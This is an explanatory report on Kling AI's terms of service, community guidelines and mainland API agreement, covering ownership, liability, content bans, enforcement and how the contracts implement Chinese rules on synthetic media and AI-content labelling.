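# Kling AI's Terms of Use and Content Rules

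## Kling and the contracts its users accept

Kling AI generates short videos from a user's written description or uploaded picture. It is owned by Kuaishou, a Chinese technology company whose short-video app averaged 417 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026). In its App Store listing, Kling AI advertises clips of up to 30 seconds that users can extend to three minutes, image generation, and a community section where people can copy and adapt one another's work.

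Kuaishou began taking applications to use Kling on 6 June 2024. Its *快手可灵AI向全球用户全面开放内测 模型效果再次升级* (2024) reports that more than a million people had applied, and over 300,000 had been admitted, by the time the company opened the web version to users worldwide in July. Kuaishou ran one site in Chinese and another in English, and at first sold paid memberships only in mainland China, and its contracts with users are split in much the same way.

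By December 2025, more than 60 million creators had made over 600 million videos with Kling, and it had worked with more than 30,000 business customers, according to Kuaishou's *可灵AI年化收入运行率在2025年12月达2.4亿美元* (2026). These totals are cumulative, so they do not show how many people use Kling each month. Revenue has since grown, passing 850 million yuan in the second quarter of 2026, more than triple the figure of a year earlier, though brokers expected the third quarter to be flat, according to DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*.

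### Two companies and two legal systems

International users contract with Kling AI Pte. Ltd., a Singapore company. The main document is the Terms of Service (Kling AI, 2026), which took effect on 21 April 2026. Clause 1.1 makes the Privacy Policy and the Community Guidelines part of the contract. The Community Guidelines list forbidden content and conduct.

Customers in mainland China who want to build Kling into their own software buy access to its API, which lets their programs send requests to Kling. They contract with Beijing Kuaishou Technology under an undated Chinese-language document, *“可灵 AI”API 付费服务协议* (the mainland API agreement).

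Kling also has a consumer agreement for mainland China, 《“可灵AI”用户服务协议》. The mainland API agreement incorporates it, but the consumer agreement's text does not appear in public searches. Everything below about mainland China therefore concerns API customers. People who use Kling through the Chinese site or inside the Kuaishou app may have different terms.

| | Terms of Service | Mainland API agreement |
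|---|---|---|
| Company | Kling AI Pte. Ltd., Singapore | Beijing Kuaishou Technology |
| Governing law | Singapore | People's Republic of China |
| Disputes | Individual arbitration in Singapore | Courts of Haidian, Beijing |
| Territory | No single territory | Mainland China only |
| Age | 13, or another local minimum | Guardian's consent below 18 |
| Commercial use of output | Only with written permission, unless the user is a paying member | Not restricted |
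| Cap on the company's liability | Six months' payments | Six months' fees |

An international user with a dispute must first try to negotiate, and then take the case to the Singapore International Arbitration Centre. Proceedings are in English, and by video where possible. Clause 13.3 prohibits class actions and other group claims, and both sides waive trial by jury. Individual arbitration in Singapore will rarely be worth the trouble over a subscription fee, so the ban on group claims probably matters more in practice than the choice of law. Under clause 12, the company also reserves for itself the right to go to any competent court, in any country, to protect its intellectual property.

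The ban on group claims has an unusual condition. If a court or tribunal strikes down part of the disputes section in a way that lets a group claim go ahead, the whole section no longer applies, including its provisions on arbitration.

Mainland API customers take disputes to the ordinary courts. Their licence to use Kling is revocable and time-limited, and they may not pass it on, even to affiliated companies. It covers only mainland China unless the parties agree otherwise, so a Beijing studio building an app for customers in Europe would need a further agreement. An international user can open an account by verifying an email address, but a mainland API customer needs a Kuaishou account, and under the attached privacy policy the company may ask for a photograph of the buyer's identity card and a face scan.

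### Versions and the change of company

The earliest dated international texts are from 29 September 2024. That day, Kling AI (2024) issued a privacy policy in the name of a different Singapore company, Lohas Games Pte Ltd, and terms for paid API access (Kling AI, 2024) that also name Lohas Games. The API terms supplement a Terms of Service, so some version of it must already have existed, but no copy is available to compare with the current one.

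Kling AI Pte. Ltd. is a separate company from Lohas Games. ACRA Watch's *KLING AI PTE. LTD*, a page of open data from Singapore's company register, lists a different company number and a registration date of 17 January 2025. ACRA Watch's *LOHAS GAMES PTE. LTD* shows that Lohas Games dates from January 2022, is still active and has the same address. The switch in the contracts must therefore have come between January 2025 and April 2026.

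The Terms of Service already named the new company in April, before the reorganisation of the Kling business that might otherwise explain the change. Kuaishou's *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (2026) dates the first announcement of the restructuring to 12 May 2026 and the investment agreement to 2 July. Kuaishou may have founded Kling AI Pte. Ltd. with a later separation in mind, but that is speculation, and a wish to keep Kling's contracts apart from a games company would explain the facts equally well.

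The reorganisation could still change which company is responsible for the contracts. Kuaishou is moving the Kling business into a subsidiary, Beijing Kling, and selling part of it to outside investors. The deal valued Kling at $15 billion before the new investment and marked its launch as an independently commercialised business, according to Caixin Global's *Kuaishou Secures Nearly $3 Billion for AI Video Unit* (2026). DoNews reported that the investment closed on 30 October 2026 and left Kuaishou with a stake of about 68%. The asset transfer has a later deadline, which 吕 (2026), in *行业最大单笔融资落定，可灵AI“单挑”字节谷歌，筹码够吗？*, gives as nine months after the last payment date. That would be the end of July 2027 if the last payment was made at closing.

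Users would have little say in a change of contracting company, because clause 15.9 of the Terms of Service lets Kling assign the contract to an affiliate or successor without asking them. The mainland API agreement defines the customer's counterparty as Beijing Kuaishou Technology "and/or" its affiliates, which might already include Beijing Kling.

There is no sign that Kling has revised the Terms of Service since April. ConductAtlas' *Kling AI Terms of Service* (2026), a page from a service that monitors companies' terms, records no change since monitoring began, and its captures of 1 and 21 October 2026 match. A third-party tracker is weaker evidence than a version history from Kling would be. The Community Guidelines are dated 8 September 2026, so they are newer than the rest of the contract. Clause 1.5 allows for such changes. Kling promises "commercially reasonable endeavors" to notify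 users of material changes, and users accept them by continuing to use the service.

The April text also shows signs of an older version. Several internal references are off by one. The section on disputes is Section 13, but its text refers to it as Section 12, and the clause on the contract's duration points to Section 13.2 for termination, which is now in 14.2. Somebody seems to have inserted a section without updating these references. It was most likely Section 5, on shared team workspaces, since removing it makes the references correct again.

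This affects at least the users in Indonesia. A supplement for that country lifts the limits on liability "mentioned in Section 7" where the company has acted negligently or with intent, but Section 7 is now about fees, and the limits are in Section 8. An arbitrator may well read the clause as its drafters meant it, but an Indonesian user would have to argue for that reading.

### Who may use Kling

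Clause 2.1 of the Terms of Service excludes anyone under 13, or under another minimum age where local law sets one. Kling AI's App Store listing is also rated 13+. Minors who meet the age requirement may register only through a parent or guardian, who accepts the contract for them.

Supplements for some countries change the age rules. In Indonesia the minimum age is 14, and an unmarried user under 21 needs an account in a parent's or guardian's name. Mexico's supplement requires explicit parental consent for users under 18. Brazil's requires a parent's consent for users aged 13 to 16 and a parent's assistance for those aged 16 to 18.

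In clause 2.1, Kling requires users to provide evidence of parental consent where the law calls for it, and invites anyone who learns of an under-age account to report it by email. The clause contains no age check at registration.

The mainland API agreement requires customers under 18 to have a guardian's consent before buying. The attached privacy policy asks guardians of children under 14 to read and accept it on the children's behalf.

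### Ownership and commercial use

The Terms of Service call what a user supplies "input" and what Kling generates from it "output". Under clause 4.4, the user, or whoever else the law recognises as the owner, holds all intellectual property rights in both, and Kling claims no ownership. Whether a generated video attracts copyright at all depends on the applicable law, so the clause does not guarantee that there are any rights to own. In a shared team workspace, everything that members make belongs to the team's owner unless the law or a separate written agreement provides otherwise.

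Clause 4.6 reduces much of the practical value of owning output, because it bars users from using, reproducing, distributing or modifying output for any commercial purpose without Kling's written permission. Someone on a free account who makes a clip for a café's advertisement may well own the clip, but would still breach the contract by running the advertisement.

Paid membership lifts this bar. Clause 3.1.2 of the Terms of Paid Service, which Kling AI (2026) released on the same day as the Terms of Service, gives paying members the right to use output for any commercial purpose except developing or offering products that compete with Kling. Where the two documents conflict, the paid terms prevail.

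The permission for commercial use applies only to members. Any user can buy credits, the units spent on each generation, but buying them does not make someone a member, so a person who only tops up an ordinary account still appears to be barred from commercial use. Clause 4.1.4 of the paid terms also forbids using credits for "any non-personal use such as for profit", which is hard to reconcile with a membership whose monthly credits are supposed to cover commercial videos. The clause is probably meant to prohibit trade in the credits themselves.

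Clause 3.1.5 ends membership benefits when the subscription period expires. The clause leaves open whether a company may keep showing an advertisement it made while subscribed, so a business planning a long campaign would do well to get an answer in writing.

The mainland API agreement is simpler. Under clause 6.3, customers who hold the rights in what they uploaded also keep any rights in the generated material, though Kuaishou tells them to judge for themselves whether such rights exist under the law at the time. Kuaishou does not restrict commercial use under clause 6.4, but it warns that generated material may infringe other people's rights and makes the customer responsible for that risk, including for what the customer's own clients put in. Here too, a separate clause, 8.1(2), forbids using the paid service to make a profit. Since clause 6.4 leaves commercial use unrestricted, clause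 8.1(2) makes sense mainly as a ban on reselling access.

### What Kling may do with users' material

Users grant Kling a free, non-exclusive licence over their input and output in exchange for the service. The licence lasts as long as the business operates and applies in every territory where it operates. Clause 4.7 allows Kling to store, publicly display, reproduce and distribute the material in any medium, and to create new works from it. Kling may also use the material for promotion and product development, or license third parties to do so, and users agree not to assert personal or property rights against these uses.

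Clause 4.7.3 lets Kling use input, along with usage and aggregated data, to train and improve its models. But clause 3.1 forbids users from using output to develop any AI model, including their own.

Clause 4.7.4 lets a user revoke the authorisation by email for all or part of the material. It refers to a user who does not want Kling to "continue" using the material, which suggests that revocation applies only to future use. The clause sets no deadline for Kling to act, and it does not require the company to retrain a model already trained on a user's video or to recall copies from third parties.

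Under clause 3.6, Kling treats everything users upload as non-confidential and tells them not to upload anything they consider secret. Privacy settings control who can see a work, but once a user publishes it, others may be able to download it or base their own work on it.

The mainland terms on training are stricter on paper. The privacy policy attached to the API agreement allows Kuaishou to use inputs and the resulting output to improve its models only after encrypting the data and removing identifying details, so that nobody can re-identify a particular person. Customers can also withdraw this permission by email. The API agreement has no equivalent of the international licence for promotional use, although the consumer agreement it incorporates might contain one.

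### Liability

Clause 8.2(h) of the Terms of Service limits Kling's total liability to what the user paid in the past six months, which is nothing for someone who has only used the free service. This cap is a fallback, because clause 8.2(f) excludes liability for direct and indirect losses altogether, as far as the law permits. Users must cover Kling's losses and legal costs, with no cap, if their content or conduct breaches the contract or the law.

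The mainland API agreement also ties what a customer can recover to six months of fees, but it defines those fees in two ways. Clause 7.4 counts the fees the customer paid over the past six months, while clause 11.16 counts the fees for services the customer used in the six months before the breach. A customer who had prepaid a large sum and used little of it would recover far less under clause 11.16, and the agreement does not specify which clause governs.

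These customers get one remedy that is not in the Terms of Service. Kuaishou commits to keeping the API available at least 99.9% of the time each month, and compensates for shortfalls with vouchers worth 10% to 50% of that month's fee. Customers must claim the vouchers within two months and can spend them only on the same service.

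## What users may not make, and what happens if they do

Kling AI's *Community Guidelines* (2026) contains most of the content rules for international users, in eight groups. The rules cover creating forbidden material as well as publishing it, so a user who generates a banned clip breaks them even if the clip stays private. They have no general exception for satire, art, journalism or teaching.

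Clause 3.1 of the Terms of Service contains a second list, which overlaps with the first but adds a ban on political use that is not in the Community Guidelines.

### Political content

The first group, "Political Security and Social Order", has four items. The first three are fairly narrow.

Item 1 bans content that incites people to overthrow a lawful government, or to disrupt the constitutional order, by violence or other unlawful means. This would cover a clip urging a crowd to storm a parliament, but not one calling on a president to resign. A drama about a coup would breach the rule only if it encouraged viewers to stage one. Kling does not define a "lawful" government, which could matter where two governments claim the same country. Whether an act is unlawful also depends on local law, so even a call to march might be risky in a country that bans street protests.

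Item 2 bans false information intended to interfere with elections or referendums. Kling's examples are false claims about voting rules, candidate eligibility and results. A video giving the wrong polling day to keep people from voting would clearly breach the rule, but an honest mistake about the date would not.

Item 3 bars users from posing as a government agency, an official media outlet or a public health authority to put out misleading information that could cause panic or disorder. This would cover a fake state-television bulletin ordering the evacuation of a city, but not a sketch set at an invented news channel, because the channel is not an official body.

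Item 4 is much broader. It covers any other content that breaks the law of the user's country or region, as well as content that "endangers national security or social stability", which need not be illegal, false or violent. Kling defines neither term and does not specify whose national security counts. Reviewers could disagree, for example, about whether footage of a peaceful strike threatens social stability. Kling makes that decision using its own "reasonable judgment". Item 4 therefore gives the company grounds to refuse a very wide range of political subjects, although the wording alone does not show how often it does so.

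### The other seven groups

| Group | What makes it a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, crime and dangerous conduct | Promoting violence or extremism, helping with crime, or encouraging people to copy dangerous acts | Instructions for making explosives |
| Sexual content | Showing, simulating or implying sexual activity, or promoting pornography | A fake sex video of a former partner |
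| Other people's rights | Attacking someone in a way that infringes their reputation, privacy or likeness; hate speech; trafficking | A clip revealing a stranger's home address |
| Minors | Showing the abuse, exploitation or endangerment of anyone under 18 | A clip of a 16-year-old smoking |
| Intellectual property | Using other people's work without permission, leaking secrets, or faking a link with a brand | An advertisement for an invented partnership with a shoe company |
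| Public order and good morals | Mocking disaster victims, insulting the dead, or spreading false information | A comedy about the victims of a real plane crash |
| Platform order | Spamming, scraping, or misusing accounts and software | Opening a new account after a ban |

The rules on minors leave the least room for judgment. They cover animated and other virtual children, and many apply regardless of the maker's purpose. As written, they prohibit an anti-smoking film that shows a teenager with a cigarette and a charity's film that depicts child neglect.

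The rules on adult sexual content are nearly as strict. They also cover scenes that only imply sex, so a love scene that would be ordinary in a mainstream film may break them, even if everyone shown has consented. Showing private body parts breaks the rules only in a sexual context, so a medical animation should be allowed.

Whether users may depict a crime depends on the likely effect on viewers. A film-maker may show a burglary unless the scene could normalise the crime, encourage it or help people imitate it. "Normalize" could be read to cover heist films, which should worry anyone making one. The ban on promoting terrorism also covers the symbols, flags and songs of terrorist groups, and it is unclear whether a documentary reconstruction may show such a flag.

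The hate-speech rule lists race, religion, caste, disability and immigration status, among other characteristics. It does not mention political opinion, but the list is open-ended.

The vaguest rule outside the political group is item 4 of the group on public order and good morals, which bans false information that is fabricated, taken out of context or deliberately exaggerated. It applies even if no one is deceived or harmed. Read literally, it could cover much fiction, which would be an odd thing to ban on a video generator. Kling most likely means fake news, and the word "information" supports that reading.

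The platform group mostly concerns conduct, but it also forbids removing the labels that mark output as AI-generated.

### Further bans in the Terms of Service

Under clause 3.1(e) of Kling AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), users need the company's written consent to use the service for any political purpose, including campaigning, advocacy and lobbying. The restriction depends on the purpose, so without consent even a candidate's truthful and polite campaign video is a breach, as is a charity's video lobbying for a clean-air law. The clause refers to "building conversations" for these purposes, which would make more sense in a chatbot's terms. The Terms of Service set out no procedure for requesting consent.

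Paid membership lifts the ban on commercial use but not the ban on political use. Clause 7.1 of Kling AI's *Terms of Paid Service* (2026) requires paying customers to follow the ordinary conduct rules, and the permission for members covers only commercial purposes. If a political party hired an advertising agency, the agency's membership would cover its commercial purpose, but the agency would still need consent for the political one.

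Users may not use Kling's output to develop or test AI models, so a researcher who ran Kling clips through a deepfake detector to help improve it would breach the terms.

Clause 3.2(iii) forbids using output about a person for purposes that could have a legal or material impact on them, such as decisions on credit, employment, housing or insurance. An insurer could not, for instance, use a Kling reconstruction of a car crash to decide a named driver's claim.

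Finally, clause 3.1(v) bans material that is objectionable in the company's "sole judgment", a lower standard than the "reasonable judgment" in the Community Guidelines. Neither document contains a rule on which prevails. A user could argue that Kling must act reasonably, but Kling could cite clause 3.1(v) in response.

The Terms of Service have supplements for five countries, and only India's adds content rules. Users there may not upload, store or share content that endangers India's unity, security or sovereignty, threatens public order, disrupts friendly foreign relations or "insults another nation". A clip mocking a neighbouring country's army could breach that last rule in India, but elsewhere it would breach the terms only if it broke one of the general rules. If the supplement conflicts with the main text, the supplement prevails.

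Breaking any local law in other countries also breaches the Community Guidelines, under item 4 of the political group.

### Example: a satirical campaign clip

Suppose a campaign volunteer with a paid membership generates a clip of a serving minister auctioning off a public hospital, and the campaign posts it a week before an election.

Clause 3.1(e) alone makes this a breach unless Kling has consented in writing, because the purpose is plainly political. The clause applies even if the joke is fair and the clip is labelled as satire.

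The other clauses are less clear:

- **Election information.** The rule in the Community Guidelines probably does not apply to an obvious caricature, which makes no claim about voting rules or results. But the examples in that rule are not exhaustive. If the clip looked like real footage of a secret sale, Kling could reasonably treat it as a fabrication meant to sway the vote.
- **Impersonation.** The rule on official bodies would matter only if the clip posed as something like an official news bulletin or a government announcement.
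- **Reputation and likeness.** The minister could complain of an insult or a personal attack. The outcome would depend largely on how much freedom local law gives people to mock politicians.
- **False information.** Satire exaggerates deliberately, which fits the wording of the ban, but it is doubtful that an obvious joke counts as information.
- **Embarrassment.** Clause 3.1(s) of the Terms of Service bans material intended to "embarrass or upset people". Political satire usually has that aim, so this clause is harder to get around.

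If none of these worked, Kling could still call the clip objectionable under clause 3.1(v).

Suppose a comedian with no link to the campaign makes the same clip for laughs. Kling does not define a "political purpose", and the comedian could argue that comedy about a politician is not campaigning or advocacy. That argument seems reasonable, but Kling could still rely on clauses 3.1(s) and 3.1(v). If the minister sued Kling over the clip, the company could use the indemnity in clause 8.2 to try to recover its legal costs from whoever made it.

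### How Kling enforces the rules

Kling AI reviews content with automated systems and human moderators, and it accepts reports from users. The company can act on a user's report once it has reviewed and confirmed it, but it may also act on content that its algorithms flag as only a "potential" violation, and it does not promise that a person will check that content first.

Kling can refuse to generate a video. The Community Guidelines do not specify whether a refused request still uses credits. Kling can also reject or block a finished work, stop displaying it, and delete comments. Clause 3.5 of the Terms of Service allows Kling to remove content after an official order or a complaint from anyone, or simply because it believes the content breaks the contract.

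Copyright complaints have the most detailed procedure. The complainant must send a signed notice identifying the original work and the infringing material, and the user may answer with a counter-notice. Kling may close the accounts of repeat infringers.

Account penalties range from limits on some functions to a temporary freeze or a permanent ban. Kling may also end paid services immediately and without warning, and it then gives no refund or compensation. The penalty is supposed to reflect the nature and severity of the breach, but Kling publishes no scale, such as a ban after three violations. Kling promises in clause 8.2 of the paid terms to notify paying customers after it suspends or ends a service.

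As written, the Terms of Service are harsher than the Community Guidelines. Clause 14.2(b) ends the contract automatically as soon as a user breaks any term. Taken literally, this means someone who makes a single banned clip loses the right to use Kling before anyone notices. The graded penalties in the Community Guidelines suggest that the company does not intend to enforce the clause this way, but clause 8.2(e) also lets it suspend or delete an account on suspicion alone. For shared workspaces, clause 5.6 allows Kling to freeze or dissolve a whole team that breaks the rules, though it is not clear whether one member's clip would be enough.

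Kling's firmest commitment to involve the authorities is its promise to report child sexual abuse material as the law requires. For other illegal conduct, it promises to cooperate with the relevant authorities, and clause 8.2(e) allows it to report suspected violations without telling the user. Kling does not specify which country's authorities it means.

Users may appeal any enforcement action under the Community Guidelines, following whatever procedure Kling publishes. Under clause 14.3 of the Terms of Service, users appeal by emailing customer support, but the clause mentions only suspended, blocked or deleted accounts. Neither document sets a deadline for a reply or provides for an independent reviewer.

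Someone who loses an appeal can still go to arbitration in Singapore. Singapore law governs the Terms of Service, but the Community Guidelines they incorporate follow the law that applies to the user. An arbitrator would therefore have to decide which law determines whether a clip broke the rules.

### Penalties for mainland API customers

Under the mainland API agreement, Kuaishou may act when it finds that a customer's app may have broken the law or the agreement. Clause 4.3 lets Kuaishou judge this itself, by the standard of an ordinary person's understanding. If it then ends the service, it keeps the customer's prepaid fees as liquidated damages, a sum agreed in advance as compensation for a breach.

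International users do not get their money back either, so the main practical difference may be how much money is at stake. A business that has prepaid for months of API use has more to lose than someone with a monthly subscription. It also faces more risk, because it could lose the whole balance over a video that one of its users made. The customer must also compensate Kuaishou for any losses.

Clause 8.1 of the agreement lists forbidden conduct, mostly theft of the service, resale and tampering. It also prohibits infringing other people's rights and harming minors. The list has no separate item on politics, so any political limits must come from Chinese law or from the other rules that the agreement incorporates.

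Clause 10.8 extends the penalties to conduct that harms the reputation or interests of Kling or its affiliated companies, even if the conduct is legal. The penalties range from a warning and a demand for correction to a permanent ban. Kuaishou may also demand any profits from reselling access, along with the cost of fines and lawyers. Clause 10.9 allows Kuaishou to keep a customer's records and report illegal conduct to the police.

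If a state body takes legal action against a customer, clause 4.1 lets Kuaishou suspend the service, after giving notice, until the matter is resolved. The agreement has no separate appeals procedure. Customers can complain through online support, by email or by post. Kuaishou promises to handle complaints promptly but sets no deadline.

### Enforcement figures

When Kuaishou (2026) announced its 2025 environmental, social and governance report, it listed several internal AI safety policies but gave no figures for refused requests, removed videos or banned Kling accounts.

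Kuaishou has disclosed more about fraud on its wider platform, where it says it has helped police solve more than 2,000 cases, according to Legal Daily's *Assisting Police in Solving Over 2,000 Fraud Cases* (2026). Without comparable figures for Kling, outsiders cannot judge how many sexual deepfakes or scam videos its checks stop or miss.

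## How the rules carry out Chinese law on synthetic media and labelling

Three sets of Chinese rules matter most to Kling. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued all three jointly with other government departments.

The oldest, the Deep Synthesis Provisions, took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The Provisions bind companies that offer deep synthesis services, companies that supply the technology, and people who use the services to make or spread content.

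The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services followed on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4, which contains the main content rules, requires providers and users to uphold "socialist core values" and bars them from generating content that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines social stability, among other things.

The Labelling Measures and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. The Measures set out who must label AI-made content, including the platforms where people post it, and the standard specifies what the labels must contain.

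*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an April 2026 overview by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, lists all of these rules as current and mentions no amendments. The newer rules it lists mostly concern other products. However, ethics-review rules in force since March 2026 apply to companies that develop AI in China and require a second review by experts for models that can steer public opinion. Rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, but they cover services such as AI companions, which hold continuing emotional conversations with users.

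A draft on digital humans could affect Kling's customers more. It would require a "digital human" notice to stay on screen as long as a virtual presenter appears. The CAC stopped taking comments on 6 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*. The state planning agency said in July that it was speeding up work on a general AI law, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

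### Whether Chinese law reaches the international service

Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Han Kun's *平衡与发展* (2023) interprets this as relief for research and for companies that use AI internally. A Beijing studio that uses Kling to make storyboards for its own staff would therefore not become a provider, but it would if it built a public app on Kling.

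Whether the Interim Measures apply depends on where the public being served is, so Kling's use of a Singapore company does not settle the question. The Terms of Service do not limit the service to a particular territory. If people in Shanghai could sign up for the international site, the CAC could argue that the Measures apply to it.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions are harder to interpret. Article 2 covers the use of deep synthesis technology "within" China to provide internet information services, and it does not mention the public. This could include a video generated by computers in Beijing for a customer in Brazil, or it could include only services provided inside China. The same uncertainty affects the Labelling Measures because they apply to providers that the earlier rules cover.

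The Interim Measures give film-makers no general exemption. Article 2 only gives priority to any separate state rules on film, news publishing and the arts, although Han Kun's 2026 overview describes film production as outside the Measures.

### How the mainland contract matches the law

The clearest links between the law and Kling's contracts are in Kuaishou's mainland API agreement and its attached privacy policy. The articles in the table are from the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

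| Duty | What the law requires | What the mainland documents provide |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | Verify users' identity and refuse publishing services to anyone unverified (Art. 9) | Users who withhold a phone number may lose publishing and generation features (policy, 1.1.3) |
| Content review | Check both inputs and results, by machine or by hand (Art. 10) | Automatic filtering (agreement, 11.9) and a right to monitor customers' use (4.1) |
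| Security assessment | Assess tools that generate faces or voices, and new functions that could sway public opinion (Arts. 15, 20) | Customers must carry out their own where required (agreement, 3.10) |
| Algorithm filing | Register with the CAC and display the filing number prominently (Art. 19) | One model's filing number (policy, 6.1); customers must also file where required (agreement, 3.10) |
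| User agreement | Remind users and technology suppliers of their security duties (Art. 8) | A list of the relevant laws and duties (agreement, 3.10) |
| Complaints | Publish a procedure and time limits (Art. 12) | A reply usually within 15 working days (policy, 10) |
| Reporting | Keep records and promptly report illegal or undesirable information (Art. 10) | Logs and user input may go to the authorities without consent (policy, 1.13) |

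Clause 3.10 passes many of these duties on to customers, depending on what they build. For example, a company that runs a public greeting-card app on Kling may need its own security assessment and algorithm filing. It must also deal with illegal content and label what the app generates.

This does not release Kuaishou from its own duties. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, both the company offering the app and the company supplying its technology must file (Han Kun, 2023). Under the Interim Measures, a company that supplies generative AI through an API is also a provider.

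In clause 11.8(9) of the mainland API agreement, Kuaishou says it only distributes, transmits and caches data, and does not process it. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that Kling generates the videos, and with Article 10, which requires a provider to review them.

#### The filing number

Clause 6.1 of the privacy policy gives the filing number for a model called Ketu (可图) as Beijing-KeTu-202404280003. According to the clause, Ketu is mainly used for Kling's content generation. If the digits contain a date, it is 28 April 2024, over a month before Kuaishou began taking applications to use Kling.

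Kuaishou may have filed its video model separately or relied on the Ketu filing. The policy is undated, so it doesn't show which filing covers Kling today. Algorithm filing falls under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, while the CAC keeps a separate list of generative AI services under the Interim Measures. The Ketu number probably belongs to that list, since it appears in the policy as a model filing number. The CAC added 48 services and 46 apps or functions to the list in January and February 2026 alone, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

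#### A broad rule on political input

Clause 6.2 of the privacy policy requires customers to make sure that their input contains nothing related to politics, violence or pornography.

Clause 6.2 goes further than the Interim Measures, whose political categories are broad but do not cover politics in general. Read literally, it rules out a school video explaining how a parliament votes. It also differs from the international ban on using Kling for political purposes, because it depends on the subject of the input rather than the customer's purpose.

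#### Reporting to the authorities

Clause 1.13 of the policy covers the user's account, the time and type of each action, network addresses, device characteristics and whatever the user entered. Kuaishou bases the clause on a separate regulation about online content, which requires platforms to report illegal or undesirable information to the authorities. Because the clause covers input, Kuaishou could presumably report someone for a prompt even if Kling never made the video.

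Clause 3.4 also requires API customers to log relevant information under the Cybersecurity Law and to hand it over when state bodies lawfully request it.

The international Terms of Service contain no comparable list of what Kling would send to the authorities.

### Following one clip from generation to posting

Suppose someone in Chengdu uses Kling's Chinese site to generate a ten-second clip of a flooded street, downloads it and posts it on a short-video app.

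A generated clip needs an explicit label, a mark that viewers can see or hear. Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires one where generated content could mislead the public, and the national standard lists text-to-video and image-to-video services as typical cases. Under the Labelling Measures, the provider must put the label on the opening frame and near the video player. The provider may also add labels in the middle and at the end.

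GB 45438-2025 is precise about the label in the video:

- It must be text at an edge or corner of the picture.
- It must include "人工智能" (artificial intelligence) or "AI", together with "生成" (generated) or "合成" (synthesised).
- The characters must be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels in a 1920 × 1080 video.
- It must stay on screen for at least two seconds at normal speed.

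The remaining eight seconds of the flood clip can therefore run without any mark on the picture.

The provider must also add an implicit label, a machine-readable field in the file's metadata whose name must contain "AIGC" (AI-generated content). The field records that the clip is AI-made, who provided the service, and a unique number for the clip. It can also hold security information such as a digital signature. The Labelling Measures encourage invisible watermarks in the picture itself but do not require them.

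A downloaded file must also contain the explicit label. The one exception, in Article 9, allows the provider to supply a copy without the label to a user who asks for it, if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The provider must keep records of who received the copy for at least six months. A film editor might want such a copy to keep a caption out of a finished shot. The exception covers only the explicit label, so the metadata should remain, and the editor must still declare and label the material before publishing it.

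**Posting.** The user must declare that the clip is AI-made and use the platform's labelling tool. The platform checks the file as well, and the notice it displays depends on what it finds:

| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Code in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| An implicit label identifying the clip as AI-made | The clip is AI-generated | 1 |
| No implicit label, but the user declares AI use | The clip may be AI-generated | 2 |
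| Neither, but an explicit label or other signs of AI | The clip is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

The platform then adds its own name and an ID number for the clip to the metadata, so that investigators can trace where the clip came from and where it spread.

The labelling system is easy to get around. A user who cuts the first two seconds and screen-records the rest gets a new file with neither label. The platform must then rely on its own detection, and if that misses the clip, viewers get no warning. Article 10 prohibits maliciously removing labels or supplying tools to do so, but this can be enforced only if the platform notices the removal.

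Providers must explain the method and style of their labels in the user agreement. The mainland API agreement mentions labelling only as one of the customer's duties and does not describe the labels. The consumer agreement it incorporates may describe them.

### Kling's brand mark

International users follow a different rule, clause 4.5 of Kling AI's Terms of Service, which requires anyone who distributes output to show one of Kling's brand names or logos on it unless the company has agreed otherwise in writing. If a clip lacks the mark for "objective reasons", the user must prominently indicate that Kling AI generated it. Adding the logo or a note in the title is enough.

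Viewers can't reliably tell from a brand mark alone that a clip is AI-made. "Kling AI" is a strong hint, but the clause also allows "Kling" and "KELING", and someone who has never heard of the company could mistake either name for that of a television channel or an editing app. None of these marks would meet the Chinese standard, because all three lack the required word for generated or synthesised, and "Kling" and "KELING" also lack "AI".

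The clause seems to be mainly about branding, since it is in the section on intellectual property and sets no minimum size or duration for the mark. A tiny logo shown only in the last frame might comply while informing very few viewers.

The Community Guidelines are closer to a disclosure rule. They prohibit the unauthorised removal, alteration or concealment of AI-generated content labels. Unlike Article 10 of the Labelling Measures, this ban does not require malice. It is unclear whether Kling's logo counts as such a label. If it does, a user who cropped it out just to fit the clip to a phone screen would breach the Guidelines.

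Clause 4.5 does not distinguish between free and paying users or specify what watermark or metadata Kling itself puts in a file. Even if a paid plan supplied clips without a visible watermark, the clause would still require the user to credit Kling. Anyone can check a clip for the Chinese implicit label by looking for an "AIGC" field in its metadata. A missing field would not prove that the footage is real, because editing software can discard metadata.

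### Enforcement of the labelling rules

The CAC began to enforce the labelling rules within three months. On 25 November 2025 it announced warnings, orders to fix problems and removals from app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*.

The action closest to Kling's business came on 28 April 2026. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the CAC had summoned the operators of three ByteDance products after inspections found that they did not label AI content effectively. The products were Dreamina, a platform for generating AI content; CapCut, a video editor; and Catbox, an app for AI characters.

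TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) reported that the regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling rules. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reported that individuals were among those punished, but Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties. Without those details, it is hard to tell how much a company like Kuaishou has to fear from a labelling failure. The Labelling Measures set no fines of their own and refer to other laws for punishment. But under Article 21 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, regulators can make a service with serious security risks stop registering new users, which could cost a growing business more than a fine.

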